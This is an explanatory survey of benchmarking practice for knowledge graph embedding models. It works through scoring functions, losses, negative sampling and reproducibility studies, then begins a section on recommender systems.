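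*On Evaluating Embedding Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (Wang, Ruffinelli and colleagues, 2018) argues that this test suits question answering better than completing a database, because every test question has an answer and a model never has to recognise that no entity fits. This objection concerns what the scores mean, but it applies equally to every model in a table.

The choice of dataset also affects the scores. FB15k, a 2013 sample of Freebase, has 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations. *RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) cites Toutanova and Chen's finding that almost 81% of its test triples follow from another triple that links the same two entities directly, often in reverse. Toutanova and Chen removed the inverse relations to make a harder version, FB15k-237. WN18RR is a similarly corrected version of WN18, a sample of WordNet. A model's MRR on FB15k can be more than twice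 its MRR on FB15k-237.

### Five scoring functions

In this field, a new model usually means a new scoring function. The differences between these functions are easy to see with short vectors, such as s = (1, 2) for the subject and o = (3, 1) for the object.

Nickel, Tresp and Kriegel (2011), in *A Three-Way Model for Collective Learning on Multi-Relational Data*, introduced RESCAL, which gives each relation a square matrix R:

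score = sᵀ R o = Σₐ Σ_b sₐ · Rₐb · o_b

If R has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 2), multiplying it by o gives (5, 2). Multiplying that by s, entry by entry, and adding the results gives a score of 5 + 4 = 9. With subject and object swapped, the score is 19, so RESCAL can represent relations that hold in only one direction. Its matrices make the model large, because a matrix for vectors of length d has d² numbers. Bordes and colleagues counted 87.8 million parameters for RESCAL on FB15k, against 0.81 million for their own model, TransE.

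TransE gives each relation a vector r and treats it as a step from subject to object:

score = −‖s + r − o‖

With r = (2, −1), s + r equals o, so the distance is 0 and the score is the highest possible. In the reverse direction, the score is −6 if distance is the sum of absolute differences. TransE has trouble with symmetric relations such as marriedTo, because s + r = o and o + r = s are both true only if r is zero, which puts both spouses at the same point.

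DistMult, from Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, keeps only the diagonal of RESCAL's matrix:

score = Σₐ sₐ · rₐ · oₐ

The diagonal of the matrix above is (1, 2), so the DistMult score is 1·1·3 + 2·2·1 = 7. Swapping subject and object never changes the score, so DistMult cannot distinguish (Washington, capitalOf, USA) from (USA, capitalOf, Washington).

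Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016), in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*, fixed this with complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, a multiple of i, where i² = −1. Their model, ComplEx, is DistMult with complex entries and one change. It uses the conjugate of the object's vector, ō, in which every imaginary part has the opposite sign, and it keeps only the real part of the result:

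score = Re( Σₐ sₐ · rₐ · ōₐ )

If each vector has a single entry, with s = 1, r = i and o = i, the ComplEx score is Re(1 · i · (−i)) = 1. Swapping s and o gives Re(i · i · 1) = −1. The score is symmetric when the relation vector has only real entries, so ComplEx can handle both symmetric and asymmetric relations.

RotatE, the model of Sun and colleagues, also uses complex numbers but goes back to measuring distance:

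score = −‖s ∘ r − o‖, where every entry of r has length 1

The symbol ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. Multiplying by a complex number of length 1 rotates a point around zero, so each relation is a set of rotations. With s = 1, r = i and o = i, a quarter turn takes s to o, and the score is 0. If s and o are swapped, the score is −2. Two half turns bring a point back to where it started, so RotatE can represent marriedTo without giving both spouses the same embedding. Two rotations in a row also make another rotation, which suits relations that follow from two others, as when a mother's husband is a father.

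### Choosing false examples

A knowledge graph lists only true facts, so a model trained on nothing else could give every triple a high score. RESCAL originally avoided this by fitting the whole table of possible triples, with 1 for known facts and 0 for everything else. TransE used negative sampling. For each true triple, Bordes and colleagues replaced the subject or the object with a random entity and trained the model to score the true triple higher than the altered one. Some altered triples happen to be true, so they are only presumed false.

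The number of false examples per true triple matters a good deal. Bordes and colleagues used one and Yang and colleagues used two. Trouillon and colleagues treated the number as a hyperparameter and found that raising it from one to ten increased MRR on FB15k by up to 8 points. In a separate run with the other settings fixed, 100 false examples gave an MRR of 73.7, compared with 69.2 in their main results, and 200 did worse than 100. The 4.5-point gain is larger than ComplEx's 3.8-point lead over DistMult in the same paper.

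Two other training methods do not use sampling. Ruffinelli, Broscheit and Gemulla (2020), in *You Can Teach an Old Dog New Tricks!*, call them 1vsAll and KvsAll. For each true triple, 1vsAll treats every other entity as a wrong answer, including any that are also correct. On FB15k-237 that is about 14,500 wrong answers per question. KvsAll takes a question such as (Germany, hasCity, ?) and labels all entities at once, marking every known answer true and the rest false. Tim Dettmers and colleagues introduced this method in 2018 with ConvE, a model that applies the small sliding filters of image-recognition networks to the vectors.

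### Loss functions

Three loss functions were common in this period. Suppose a true triple has a score of 2 and three false ones have scores of 1, 0 and −1.

Bordes and colleagues trained TransE with a margin loss that adds up max(0, γ + false score − true score) over the false triples, where the margin γ is a hyperparameter. With γ = 1, all three terms are 0 because the true triple already scores at least 1 higher than each false triple, so these triples no longer change the model.

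Binary cross-entropy, which Trouillon and colleagues introduced to the field, treats each triple separately. It converts a score x to a probability with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), then adds up −log σ(x) for the true triple and −log σ(−x) for each false one. The total here is 0.13 + 1.31 + 0.69 + 0.31, about 2.45. More than half comes from the false triple with a score of 1, even though the model ranks it below the true one.

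Softmax cross-entropy compares the scores with each other:

loss = −log( e^(true score) / sum of e^(score) over all the triples )

In the example it is 0.44. Rudolf Kadlec and colleagues retrained DistMult with this loss in 2017, and Lacroix and colleagues combined it with 1vsAll in 2018.

The best loss can depend on the model. In preliminary runs, Trouillon and colleagues found binary cross-entropy better than the margin loss for every model except TransE. Using one loss for a whole comparison may therefore favour some models. A model can also remain associated with its first loss for years. For example, *Graph-Embedding Empowered Entity Retrieval* (2025) still describes ComplEx with binary cross-entropy.

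### Reciprocal relations and the cubic penalty

Lacroix, Usunier and Obozinski (2018) studied two further tricks in *Canonical Tensor Decomposition for Knowledge Base Completion*. The first gives each relation a reciprocal. For every training triple, such as (Einstein, bornIn, Ulm), they added a reversed one, (Ulm, bornIn⁻¹, Einstein), with a separate vector for bornIn⁻¹. The model then answers (?, bornIn, Ulm) as (Ulm, bornIn⁻¹, ?), so it only has to predict objects. ConvE used the same idea. *Performance*, a page in the documentation of AmpliGraph, a software library for these models, notes that published ConvE results depend on a test procedure that, unlike the standard one, requires reciprocal relations.

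The second trick is a regulariser called N3, which penalises the cubes of the vector entries. For each training triple it adds

(λ / 3) · Σₐ ( |sₐ|³ + |rₐ|³ + |oₐ|³ )

to the loss, where λ sets its strength. Only the vectors in the current triple pay the penalty, so frequent entities pay it more often.

A cubic penalty suits a score that multiplies three numbers. Suppose one position in the vectors contributes s·r·o = 8 to the score. The average of the three cubes is smallest when all three numbers are 2, and it is then 8, the same as the contribution. The average of the squares, the usual penalty, would be only 4. Eight positions that contribute 1 each would add up to 8 under either penalty. The squared penalty therefore favors packing the score into a few positions, while the cubic penalty is the same either way. Lacroix and colleagues prove more generally that the cubic penalty corresponds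 to a norm (a consistent measure of size) on the full table of scores, and that the unweighted squared penalty doesn't.

They tested both tricks on ComplEx and on CP, a decomposition from 1927 that works like DistMult but gives each entity one vector as a subject and another as an object. All models had the same grid of 28 configurations on these two datasets. The scores are MRR:

| Model | Regulariser | Reciprocal relations | FB15k | FB15k-237 |
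|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplEx, copied from earlier papers | various | no | 70 | 25 |
| ComplEx | N3 | no | 80 | 35 |
| ComplEx | squared | yes | 86 | 35 |
| ComplEx | N3 | yes | 86 | 37 |
| CP | N3 | no | 46 | 33 |
| CP | squared | yes | 86 | 34 |
| CP | N3 | yes | 86 | 36 |

Reciprocal relations raised CP's score on FB15k from 46 to 86. One likely reason is that they make every entity appear as both subject and object, so its two vectors are trained on the same facts, but Lacroix and colleagues say they have no strong theoretical explanation for an effect this large. N3 made no difference on FB15k and added about 2 points on FB15k-237.

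On FB15k-237, the copied ComplEx score is 25 and the best new one is 37. Ten of those 12 points were gained without reciprocal relations. N3 doesn't explain those 10 points either, because Lacroix and colleagues saw no apparent difference between N3 and the squared penalty in that setting. They suggest the gain came from a different loss, a wider search, and vectors of length 2,000 where earlier papers had used about 200. Crediting N3 with the full 12-point difference would overstate its effect about sixfold.

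The tricks also interact with ordinary hyperparameters. On FB15k, the batch size (how many triples the model processes before each update) had a large effect, and adding reciprocal relations reversed which batch size worked better. Optimization settings together could shift MRR by as much as 10 points. Adding a new trick to an old model without retuning these settings can therefore make both look worse than they are.

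### Self-adversarial negative sampling

Random false examples soon become too easy. A model quickly learns that Ulm is not a person, and a triple that claims otherwise contributes almost nothing to training. Sun and colleagues proposed giving more weight to the false triples that the current model finds most plausible. For n false triples with scores f₁ to fₙ, the weight of triple j is

pⱼ = exp(α · fⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(α · fᵢ)

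The temperature α controls how uneven the weights are, and α = 0 makes them all equal. The weights then enter a form of binary cross-entropy, in which d is the distance (the negative of the score) and γ a fixed margin:

loss = −log σ(γ − d_true) − Σⱼ pⱼ · log σ(dⱼ − γ)

With γ = 9, the best value Sun and colleagues found for RotatE on FB15k-237, three false triples at distances 8, 10 and 13 have losses of 1.31, 0.31 and 0.02. If each has a weight of one third, together they add 0.55 to the loss. With α = 1, the weights are 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%, and the triples add 1.19, nearly all of it from the triple at distance 8, which the model still places inside the margin. This weighting is risky because a very plausible "false" triple is more likely than a random one to be a true fact missing from the graph.

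Sun and colleagues described the method as general and applicable to many existing models, so it counts as a training trick. It was still in use in 2023, when *Entity-Agnostic Representation Learning for Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Graph Embedding* called the loss "widely used".

### Why a copied score can't be credited to the model

Ruffinelli and colleagues listed the training methods used in seven well-known publications. The table below follows their list and adds RotatE from its own paper. L2 is a penalty on squared values. AdaGrad and Adam are optimizers that adjust the step size for each parameter during training, whereas TransE used plain gradient descent with a constant step size.

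| Model | Loss | False examples | Regulariser | Optimizer | Reciprocal relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESCAL, 2011 | squared error | all triples | L2 | alternating least squares | no |
| TransE, 2013 | margin | random sample | unit-length entity vectors | gradient descent | no |
| DistMult, 2014 | margin | random sample | L2 | AdaGrad | no |
| ComplEx, 2016 | binary cross-entropy | random sample | L2 | AdaGrad | no |
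| DistMult, retrained 2017 | softmax cross-entropy | random sample | L2 | Adam | no |
| ConvE, 2018 | binary cross-entropy | KvsAll | dropout | Adam | yes |
| ComplEx, retrained 2018 | softmax cross-entropy | 1vsAll | N3 | AdaGrad | yes |
| RotatE, 2019 | binary cross-entropy with margin | self-adversarial sample | none | Adam | no |

Every new model after RESCAL changed at least one training choice along with the scoring function. Ruffinelli and colleagues note that authors did not always run an ablation, which removes one change at a time and can show how much each contributed.

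The amount of hyperparameter search also differed. Yang and colleagues report a single configuration for all their models. The listed search ranges allow 36 combinations for TransE in Bordes and colleagues' paper, 168 for RotatE, and 1,176 for ComplEx in 2016. Bordes and colleagues also had to switch off RESCAL's regulariser to run it at this scale, and TransE beat it by 3 points of Hits@10 on FB15k.

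Some researchers did retrain their baselines, and their results show how much a copied score can mislead. Yang and colleagues trained TransE themselves and got a Hits@10 of 53.9 on FB15k, against the published 47.1. They attributed the difference mainly to AdaGrad. Two years later, Trouillon and colleagues retrained DistMult alongside ComplEx. DistMult's Hits@10 on FB15k rose from the 57.7 in its original paper to 82.4, and ComplEx reached 84.0. ComplEx led by 1.6 points under shared training, but would have appeared to lead by 26 if they had copied the original DistMult score.

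Trouillon and colleagues copied the score of one rival, HolE, instead of running it themselves, because they lacked time to write an efficient version. On FB15k, HolE had an MRR of 52.4 and ComplEx 69.2. The next year, Hayashi and Shimbo showed in *On the Equivalence of Holographic and Complex Embeddings for Link Prediction* (2017) that the two models are mathematically equivalent. The gap of almost 17 points must therefore have come largely from other differences, such as the loss, the size of the vectors and the hyperparameter search. Trouillon and colleagues had already named the loss as one cause.

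The RotatE paper contains both kinds of comparison. Its main table for FB15k-237 lists RotatE at 33.8 and TransE at 29.4, a score copied from another paper. An appendix gives re-runs of both models, with and without self-adversarial sampling:

| Model | Ordinary negative sampling | Self-adversarial sampling |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | 29.7 | 33.2 |
| RotatE | 29.7 | 33.8 |

Self-adversarial sampling added 3.5 points to TransE's MRR and 4.1 to RotatE's. RotatE's new scoring function added nothing without this sampling and 0.6 points with it. A table that copies the old model's score from an earlier paper compares only the old model with old training and the new model with new training, and the scores for the other two combinations can't be calculated from these. The 0.6-point gain may be real, since RotatE's MRR varied by only about 0.1 across three seeds, but it depends on the loss. With the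 margin loss and self-adversarial sampling, TransE scored 33.3 and RotatE scored 32.2.

Scoring functions can still matter a lot. On FB15k, which has many symmetric relations, the new training raised TransE's MRR to 73.5, from a figure of 46.3 copied from an earlier paper, but TransE still trailed RotatE by 6 points. The gap is widest on WN18RR, where almost every word has a symmetric relation such as similarTo. A small TransE with self-adversarial sampling had an MRR of 22.3 there, against 47.6 for RotatE. RotatE's vectors were ten times as long, which may explain part of the difference, but TransE's formula also represents symmetric relations poorly.

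## Knowledge graph embeddings: old models retrained, 2017 to 2026

Researchers can separate the effect of a scoring function from the effect of its training method by retraining old models with newer training tricks. Several groups did this between 2017 and 2020, and models from as early as 2011 performed about as well as much newer ones. However, the groups chose different search spaces and did not always rank the models the same way.

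### DistMult, four times over

In *Knowledge Base Completion*, Kadlec, Bajgar and Kleindienst (2017) retrained DistMult, an old model and one of the simplest, without changing its scoring function. They used softmax cross-entropy and Adam, and varied the vector length, the batch size and the number of false triples per true one. The same IBM researchers later calculated how the expected best score grows with the number of trials.

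DistMult already had three published results on FB15k: the original from Yang and colleagues, one from Toutanova and Chen, and one from Trouillon and colleagues. The scoring function is the same in every row of this table:

| Year | Hits@10 on FB15k | MRR on FB15k |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 57.7 | 35.0 |
| 2015 | 79.7 | 55.5 |
| 2016 | 82.4 | 65.4 |
| 2017 | 89.3 | 79.8 |

In 2016 DistMult trailed ComplEx by 1.6 points in Hits@10. The 2017 version beat that ComplEx score by 5.3 points, though nobody had yet retuned ComplEx in the same way. Batch size had a particularly large effect. When Kadlec and colleagues raised it from 16 to 2,048 and kept the other settings fixed, Hits@10 rose by 14.2 points. The best batch size and the best number of false triples on FB15k were both the largest values they tried, so a wider search might have found a better score.

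"Knowledge Base Completion: Baselines Strike Back" (2017) reported that a tuned DistMult beat 27 of 29 models on Hits@10. Three of the 29 are earlier versions of DistMult, and the count of 27 also depends on an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several trained models. A single DistMult model beat all but one rival on FB15k, but on WN18 it trailed four by 0.1 to 1.8 points.

On WN18, tuning could not make up for DistMult's inability to represent one-way relations, which are common in WordNet. The tuned model usually ranked the correct answer in the top ten, but often not first. Its MRR was 79.7, against 94.1 for ComplEx and 83.0 for the original DistMult. Kadlec and colleagues suggested that the field pay more attention to MRR and to Hits@1, the share of questions where the correct answer ranks first. They called their work preliminary and asked for a large comparison like the one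 Levy and colleagues had run for word vectors.

### Five models in one search space

Ruffinelli and colleagues ran such a comparison in 2020 on the two harder datasets, FB15k-237 and WN18RR. They compared RESCAL, TransE, DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE, and put most of the field's training tricks into one search space. It included negative sampling, 1vsAll and KvsAll; the margin loss and both kinds of cross-entropy; reciprocal relations; three penalties on the size of the vectors; dropout; and two optimizers. Vectors could have 128, 256 or 512 entries.

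The search had three stages:

1. For each valid pairing of training type and loss, they tried 30 configurations. They took these from a Sobol sequence, which spreads points more evenly over the search space than random drawing does. Four of the models had seven valid pairings, which makes 210 trials each. TransE had two, which makes 60.
2. They ran 20 more trials with Bayesian optimisation to refine numerical settings such as the learning rate and the dropout rates.
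3. They trained the best configuration five times from scratch and kept the run with the best validation score.

The last step slightly favours a lucky run. The standard deviation of MRR over the five runs was at most 0.3 points, so the formula for the expected best of five gives a gain of at most about 0.35 points.

The table compares the first MRR that anyone reported for each model with the score after this search:

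| Model | FB15k-237, first reported | FB15k-237, re-tuned | WN18RR, first reported | WN18RR, re-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESCAL (2011) | 27.0 | 35.7 | 42.0 | 46.7 |
| TransE (2013) | 29.4 | 31.3 | 22.6 | 22.8 |
| DistMult (2014) | 24.1 | 34.3 | 43.0 | 45.2 |
| ComplEx (2016) | 24.7 | 34.8 | 44.0 | 47.5 |
| ConvE (2018) | 32.5 | 33.9 | 43.0 | 44.2 |

On FB15k-237, ConvE originally led ComplEx by 7.8 points. The low scores for ComplEx and DistMult come from the paper that introduced ConvE, so re-running a baseline does not help much if the re-run is poorly tuned. After the shared search, ComplEx had gained 10.1 points and ConvE 1.4, and ConvE trailed ComplEx, DistMult and RESCAL. The neglected baseline had also gained the most among the language models of 2017. RESCAL, the oldest model in the table, came within 0.1 points of the 35.8 published for TuckER, a 2019 model.

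The gap between the best and the worst of the five models shrank from 8.4 points to 4.4, and to 1.8 without TransE. For every model, only a few configurations came near the best score. ConvE had the highest median on FB15k-237, so someone who trained each model once, with random settings, would probably have found ConvE the strongest. It fell behind only when the comparison used each model's best configuration out of a couple of hundred.

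### Which settings mattered

Ruffinelli and colleagues estimated the importance of each setting by comparing the best configuration they had found with the best one that used a different value for that setting. The loss function stood out, with softmax cross-entropy performing best for all five models on both datasets. Switching to the best alternative loss lowered MRR on FB15k-237 by 3.8 points for ComplEx, 3.1 for DistMult and 7.1 for TransE, but by only 0.9 for RESCAL and 0.4 for ConvE. They found softmax cross-entropy's advantage surprising because it suits questions with one right answer, and many knowledge-graph questions have several.

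For models other than TransE, changing the vector length, batch size, regulariser or use of reciprocal relations lowered the score by half a point or less on FB15k-237, and by 1.0 to 1.3 points on WN18RR. Even these small drops may overstate the importance of the settings, because a drop can never be smaller than the gap between the best configuration and the runner-up, whatever caused that gap. For RESCAL on FB15k-237, the drop is exactly 0.5 for all four settings, probably because the runner-up differed from the best configuration in all of them.

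The best value of a setting can differ between models even when the setting has little effect on the best score. On FB15k-237, negative sampling was best for DistMult and ComplEx. On WN18RR, KvsAll was best for DistMult and 1vsAll for ComplEx. RESCAL did best with no penalty on its vectors on FB15k-237 and with a cubic penalty on WN18RR. Ruffinelli and colleagues therefore warned against comparing models on a small grid, since the result may depend on which values the grid includes. Their first stage took about as many trials as a modest grid search, and the 20 trials after it almost always improved the test score only marginally.

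### Better settings outside the search

Ruffinelli and colleagues acknowledged that the five scores are not the best these models can reach. In their preliminary experiments, a ComplEx configuration reached an MRR of 49.0 on WN18RR, compared with 47.5 from the search, and a RESCAL configuration reached 36.3 on FB15k-237, compared with 35.7. They left both out because they wanted a comparison without manual intervention. The RotatE paper had reported 33.3 for TransE on FB15k-237, two points above its score from the search. That run used self-adversarial sampling, which the search space did not include.

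These differences are as large as many of the gaps between re-tuned models. The study is therefore good evidence that training explained much of the early differences, but weaker evidence for the exact ranking of the five models.

Vector length also affects scores. ComplEx with the N3 regulariser, from Lacroix and colleagues, had already reached 37.0 on FB15k-237 and 49.0 on WN18RR with vectors of length 2,000, about four times the longest in the shared search. No model in the search matched either score. RESCAL is hard to scale to that length because each of its relation matrices would have four million entries, so its lead over ComplEx on FB15k-237 may hold only at moderate sizes.

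### Training on every false answer

Jain, Rathi and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Base Completion*, focused on the number of false examples used in training. They trained ComplEx with every entity in the graph as a possible wrong answer, instead of a small sample. Its MRR rose from 81 to 86 on FB15k and from 51 to 58 on YAGO3-10, a larger dataset of facts drawn mostly from Wikipedia. The higher scores equal those of ComplEx with N3 in the same experiments, although the new version used only the ordinary squared penalty. SimplE, a 2018 relative of ComplEx, rose from 73 to 85 on FB15k. Jain and colleagues concluded that any new model should have to beat this version of ComplEx.

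As the number of false triples for ComplEx on FB15k increased from 100 to 14,000, MRR rose steeply at first and levelled off at around 2,000, well short of the full set. This fits the earlier results, in which DistMult did best in 2017 with 2,000 false triples and the best ComplEx configuration in the shared search on FB15k-237 sampled several hundred.

Training against every entity takes much less memory for some models than for others. ComplEx and DistMult multiply vectors, so one matrix multiplication can score a batch of questions against all entities. TransE and RotatE measure distances, which requires a separate difference vector for every pair of question and entity. With 1,000 questions, vectors of length 100 and the 14,951 entities of FB15k, the difference vectors contain about 1.5 billion numbers, while the inputs to the matrix multiplication contain about 1.6 million. Jain and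 colleagues reduced the memory RotatE needed by using short vectors and adding up the updates from several small batches. RotatE's MRR rose by 3 points on FB15k, FB15k-237 and YAGO3-10, and by a point or less on the two WordNet datasets. A comparison that gives every model the same small sample of false examples therefore puts some models that could easily use more at a disadvantage.

### Twenty-one models

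*Bringing Light Into the Dark* (Ali, Berrendorf and colleagues, 2020) was the largest study of the period, covering 21 models and using 24,804 GPU hours, or about 2.8 years on a single GPU. Ali, Berrendorf and colleagues rebuilt all the models in one software library, PyKEEN. They tried to reproduce published results using the settings in the original papers, then searched for new settings.

Only 4 of 13 reproduced results on FB15k, and 5 of 13 on WN18, came within 5% of the published scores. TuckER's MRR on FB15k was 79.0 against a published 79.5, but ComplEx's was 21.9 against a published 69.2. A failed reproduction does not prove that the original score was wrong, because the new code may differ from the old in ways that call for other settings. For example, Ali and colleagues needed 4,000 passes through the training data to match TransE's published result on WN18, although the original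 paper reported 1,000.

Missing information caused other failures. Only 6 of 15 papers came with both source code and a full description of the experiment, and 4 of the 15 models had no official code. Sometimes the code contained steps that the paper left out. The ConvE paper, for example, does not mention adding reversed triples to the training data, a step that seems essential for reproducing the results.

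Results also depend on how the evaluation code handles ties. When a model gives several entities the same score, the code needs a rule for where to rank the correct one. Optimistic code puts it first among the tied entities, pessimistic code puts it last, and realistic code takes the average of the two. If a useless model gave all 14,541 entities of FB15k-237 the same score, optimistic code would rank every correct answer first and report an MRR of 100%, while realistic code would rank it near 7,271st. Something close to this happened with SimplE, whose official code limits scores to between −20 and 20. In the reproduction on FB15k, its average Hits@10 was 51.9 with optimistic ranking and 0.05 with realistic ranking. Equal tuning therefore doesn't make results comparable if the papers treat ties differently.

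In the second part of the study, Ali and colleagues combined each model with five losses and two training methods, with and without reciprocal relations. For each combination, they ran a random search over the remaining settings, limited to 100 trials or 24 hours. The choice of combination often mattered more than the choice of model. On FB15k-237, ComplEx's Hits@10 ranged from 21.8 to 44.8 depending on the combination, while the best scores of the top eleven models were within about 8 points of each other. ConvE reached 49.2 when trained against all entities, but never more than 8.3 with negative sampling.

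Some older models did very well, including TransE, which reached a Hits@10 of 57.0 on WN18RR, higher than most published results at the time. But Hits@10 makes TransE look better than MRR does on this dataset. In the study by Ruffinelli and colleagues, TransE beat RESCAL there on Hits@10, 52.0 to 51.7, but had less than half of RESCAL's MRR because it often placed the correct answer in the top ten but seldom first.

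### Two fair comparisons, two rankings

Five models appear in both large studies, with Hits@10 on FB15k-237 as a common measure:

| Model | First reported | Ruffinelli and colleagues | Ali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESCAL | 42.7 | 54.1 | 46.5 |
| TransE | 46.5 | 49.7 | 46.4 |
| DistMult | 41.9 | 53.1 | 47.4 |
| ComplEx | 42.8 | 53.6 | 44.8 |
| ConvE | 50.1 | 52.1 | 49.2 |

ConvE comes first in one study and fourth in the other. All five models did worse in the study by Ali and colleagues, even though it allowed up to 1,400 trials per model, against 230 at most in the other. (The 24-hour limit seems to have cut many searches short, since they averaged about 61 trials each.)

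The search spaces probably explain much of the difference. For FB15k-237, Ali and colleagues used only the Adam optimizer, vectors of up to 256 entries, and learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1, and their listed ranges include no dropout or penalty on the vectors. In the other study, the best ComplEx and DistMult configurations used AdaGrad with learning rates above 0.15 and heavy dropout, and the best RESCAL configuration used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0007. Of the five models, only ConvE had its best learning rate within Ali and colleagues' range, and it lost the least, 2.9 points against 8.8 for ComplEx. Ali and colleagues thought further search on FB15k-237 could bring their results up to the state of the art.

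The two studies also differ on which loss is best. Softmax cross-entropy performed best throughout one study. In the other, Ali and colleagues found no loss consistently best, although they used softmax cross-entropy only when training against all entities, never with negative sampling. The margin loss was weakest overall in their results, but it gave TransE its best score on FB15k-237.

### Different libraries

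Researchers who want to re-run these models usually start from a software library. *KGATE* tests whether it matters which one. Loire, Brière and colleagues (2026), in *KGATE*, introduced a new library of that name and compared it with six others. They trained TransE for 100 passes through the data with the same vector length, loss, batch size, learning rate and seed in each library, as far as each allowed. These are the MRR scores on FB15k-237:

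| Library | MRR |
|---|---|
| TorchKGE | 24.2 |
| PyTorch Geometric | 23.8 |
| KGATE | 23.4 |
| AmpliGraph | 15.5 |
| DGL-KE | 8.7 |
| PyKEEN | 7.9 |
| LibKGE | 5.9 |

Results differ partly because libraries fill gaps in the original papers differently. The DistMult paper describes rescaling the entity vectors to length 1 after each update, but its main formula omits this step, and no code was released with it. TorchKGE rescales the vectors once per pass through the data. PyKEEN uses a different measure of length and also penalises the relation vectors. PyTorch Geometric, AmpliGraph and DGL-KE do neither. Users often can't change these choices without editing the library's code.

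Loire and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare models only within one library. Their figures support this for untuned runs, but they do not show that some libraries are worse than others. LibKGE is at the bottom of the table, but Ruffinelli and colleagues, who built it, used it to bring TransE to 31.3 on the same dataset after a proper hyperparameter search. The shared settings suited some implementations better than others. Someone who re-runs a baseline in a new library with the original paper's hyperparameters could therefore get a poor score without making any mistake, and would need to tune it again.

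### Different seeds

Tuning studies usually check their results by repeating runs with several seeds. In *Link Prediction or Perdition*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) did this for seven models on three datasets, with five seeds each. On FB15k-237, the standard deviation of MRR was 0.1 or 0.2 points for every model they could run, which is too small to explain the 8 to 10 points that older models gained through tuning. One clear exception was RotatE on WN18RR, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points.

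The individual predictions were far less stable. Two RotatE runs on FB15k-237 that differed only in their seeds shared an average of 4.3 of their top ten answers per question. For about a quarter of the questions, no entity appeared in the top ten of all five runs. TransE was much steadier, with nearly eight shared answers out of ten. MRR does not measure this instability because it depends only on the rank of the correct answer. Two models with the same MRR can therefore give very different top predictions to someone who wants to add them to a database or test them in a laboratory.

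Changing only the starting values, the order of the triples, the false examples or the dropout was enough to cause this instability, as was running the same code with the same seed on a different type of GPU. When Méroué and colleagues combined the predictions of several runs by voting, the lists agreed more, but substantial differences remained.

A small spread across seeds is also weak evidence for a ranking. Méroué and colleagues measured scores on FB15k-237 of 31.5 for TransE and 28.8 for RotatE, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The RotatE paper reported the opposite ranking, with best scores of 33.3 for TransE and 33.8 for RotatE, and also a spread of about 0.1 for RotatE. Méroué and colleagues had searched only vector lengths and learning rates, 18 configurations in all, because they wanted models of varying quality rather than the best settings. Running more seeds would make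 each ranking look more certain but would not resolve the disagreement.

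## Recommender systems and image models re-run under one protocol, 2019 to 2023

A recommender system picks films, songs or products for each user. The research task resembles link prediction, because the model uses records of which users chose which items to rank what a user might choose next. Neural networks came to dominate this research within a few years, and many papers claimed clear gains over earlier methods. From 2019, several groups tested these claims by running new and old models on the same data with the same scoring code. Researchers working on image models did the same.

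### Neural recommenders against simple ones

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, searched four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018 for papers on neural models that give each user a short ranked list of items. Where code or data were missing, they wrote to the authors and waited 30 days. They found 18 papers and could reproduce 7.

They then compared the seven neural models with a few much simpler methods. ItemKNN recommends items similar to those the user already chose, and counts two items as similar if largely the same users chose them. UserKNN recommends items chosen by users with similar histories. P³α takes a short random walk from the user to items, to other users and on to new items, and RP³β does the same but ranks popular items lower. The simplest method recommends the most popular items to everyone. Each simple method got 35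 trials of Bayesian optimisation per dataset, except the popularity list, which has nothing to tune. The neural models mostly ran with the settings reported as best in their original papers.

For six of the seven neural models, a simple method often did better. The table gives one or two results per model, as percentages. Hit rate@10 is the recommender version of Hits@10, with one held-out item per user. Recall@20 is the share of a user's held-out items that appear in the top 20, and precision@10 is the share of the ten recommendations that are held-out items.

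| Neural model (dataset) | Measure | Neural model | Best simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMN (Epinions) | Hit rate@10 | 49.5 | 66.4 (popularity list) |
| MCRec (MovieLens 100K) | Precision@10 | 30.8 | 33.3 (ItemKNN) |
| CVAE (CiteULike-a) | Recall@50 | 7.7 | 18.4 (ItemKNN with article content) |
| CDL (CiteULike-a) | Recall@50 | 5.4 | 21.4 (ItemKNN on article content only) |
| SpectralCF (MovieLens 1M) | Recall@20 | 18.4 | 29.1 (RP³β) |
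| NeuMF (Pinterest) | Hit rate@10 | 87.2 | 87.4 (ItemKNN) |
| NeuMF (MovieLens 1M) | Hit rate@10 | 71.2 | 67.2 (RP³β) |
| Mult-VAE (Netflix) | Recall@20 | 26.3 | 22.0 (RP³β) |

Some of these gaps are very large, but others are too small to matter. For example, NeuMF and ItemKNN are nearly tied on Pinterest. On MovieLens 1M, NeuMF beat every simple method and lost only to SLIM, a linear model from 2011, which scored 71.6 after tuning. CVAE and CDL did better on some versions of their data when the recommendation list had 100 items or more, though few people read a list that long.

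Mult-VAE was the one clear success, since it beat all the simple methods in every test. Its lead over a tuned SLIM on the Netflix data was narrower. Mult-VAE had higher recall, but the two were level on NDCG, a measure that gives more credit to relevant items near the top of the list.

*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), an extended version of the study, covered 12 reproducible models and found that simple methods could beat 11 of them. One reason this had gone unnoticed is that papers often compared new neural models only with other neural models. Several papers at the time used NeuMF as their state-of-the-art baseline, so a model could beat it and still perform worse than a method from the 1990s. Simple methods don't always win either, and *Top-N Recommendation Algorithms* (2022) notes that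 independent comparisons often find no clear winner across datasets.

### Five years of progress on MovieLens 10M

Many of those papers chose their own datasets and measures, which makes mistakes easy to miss. Results on MovieLens 10M, a set of ten million film ratings, ought to be more reliable because many groups used it in the same way and reported statistically significant gains. The task is to predict the rating a user gave a film, and predictions are scored by root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, so lower is better.

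The standard baseline is matrix factorization, which gives each user and each film a vector and predicts a high rating when the two vectors match:

predicted rating = Σₐ userₐ · filmₐ

With (1, 2) for the user and (1.5, 1) for the film, the prediction is 1 × 1.5 + 2 × 1 = 3.5 stars. Practical versions also correct for generous users and well-liked films.

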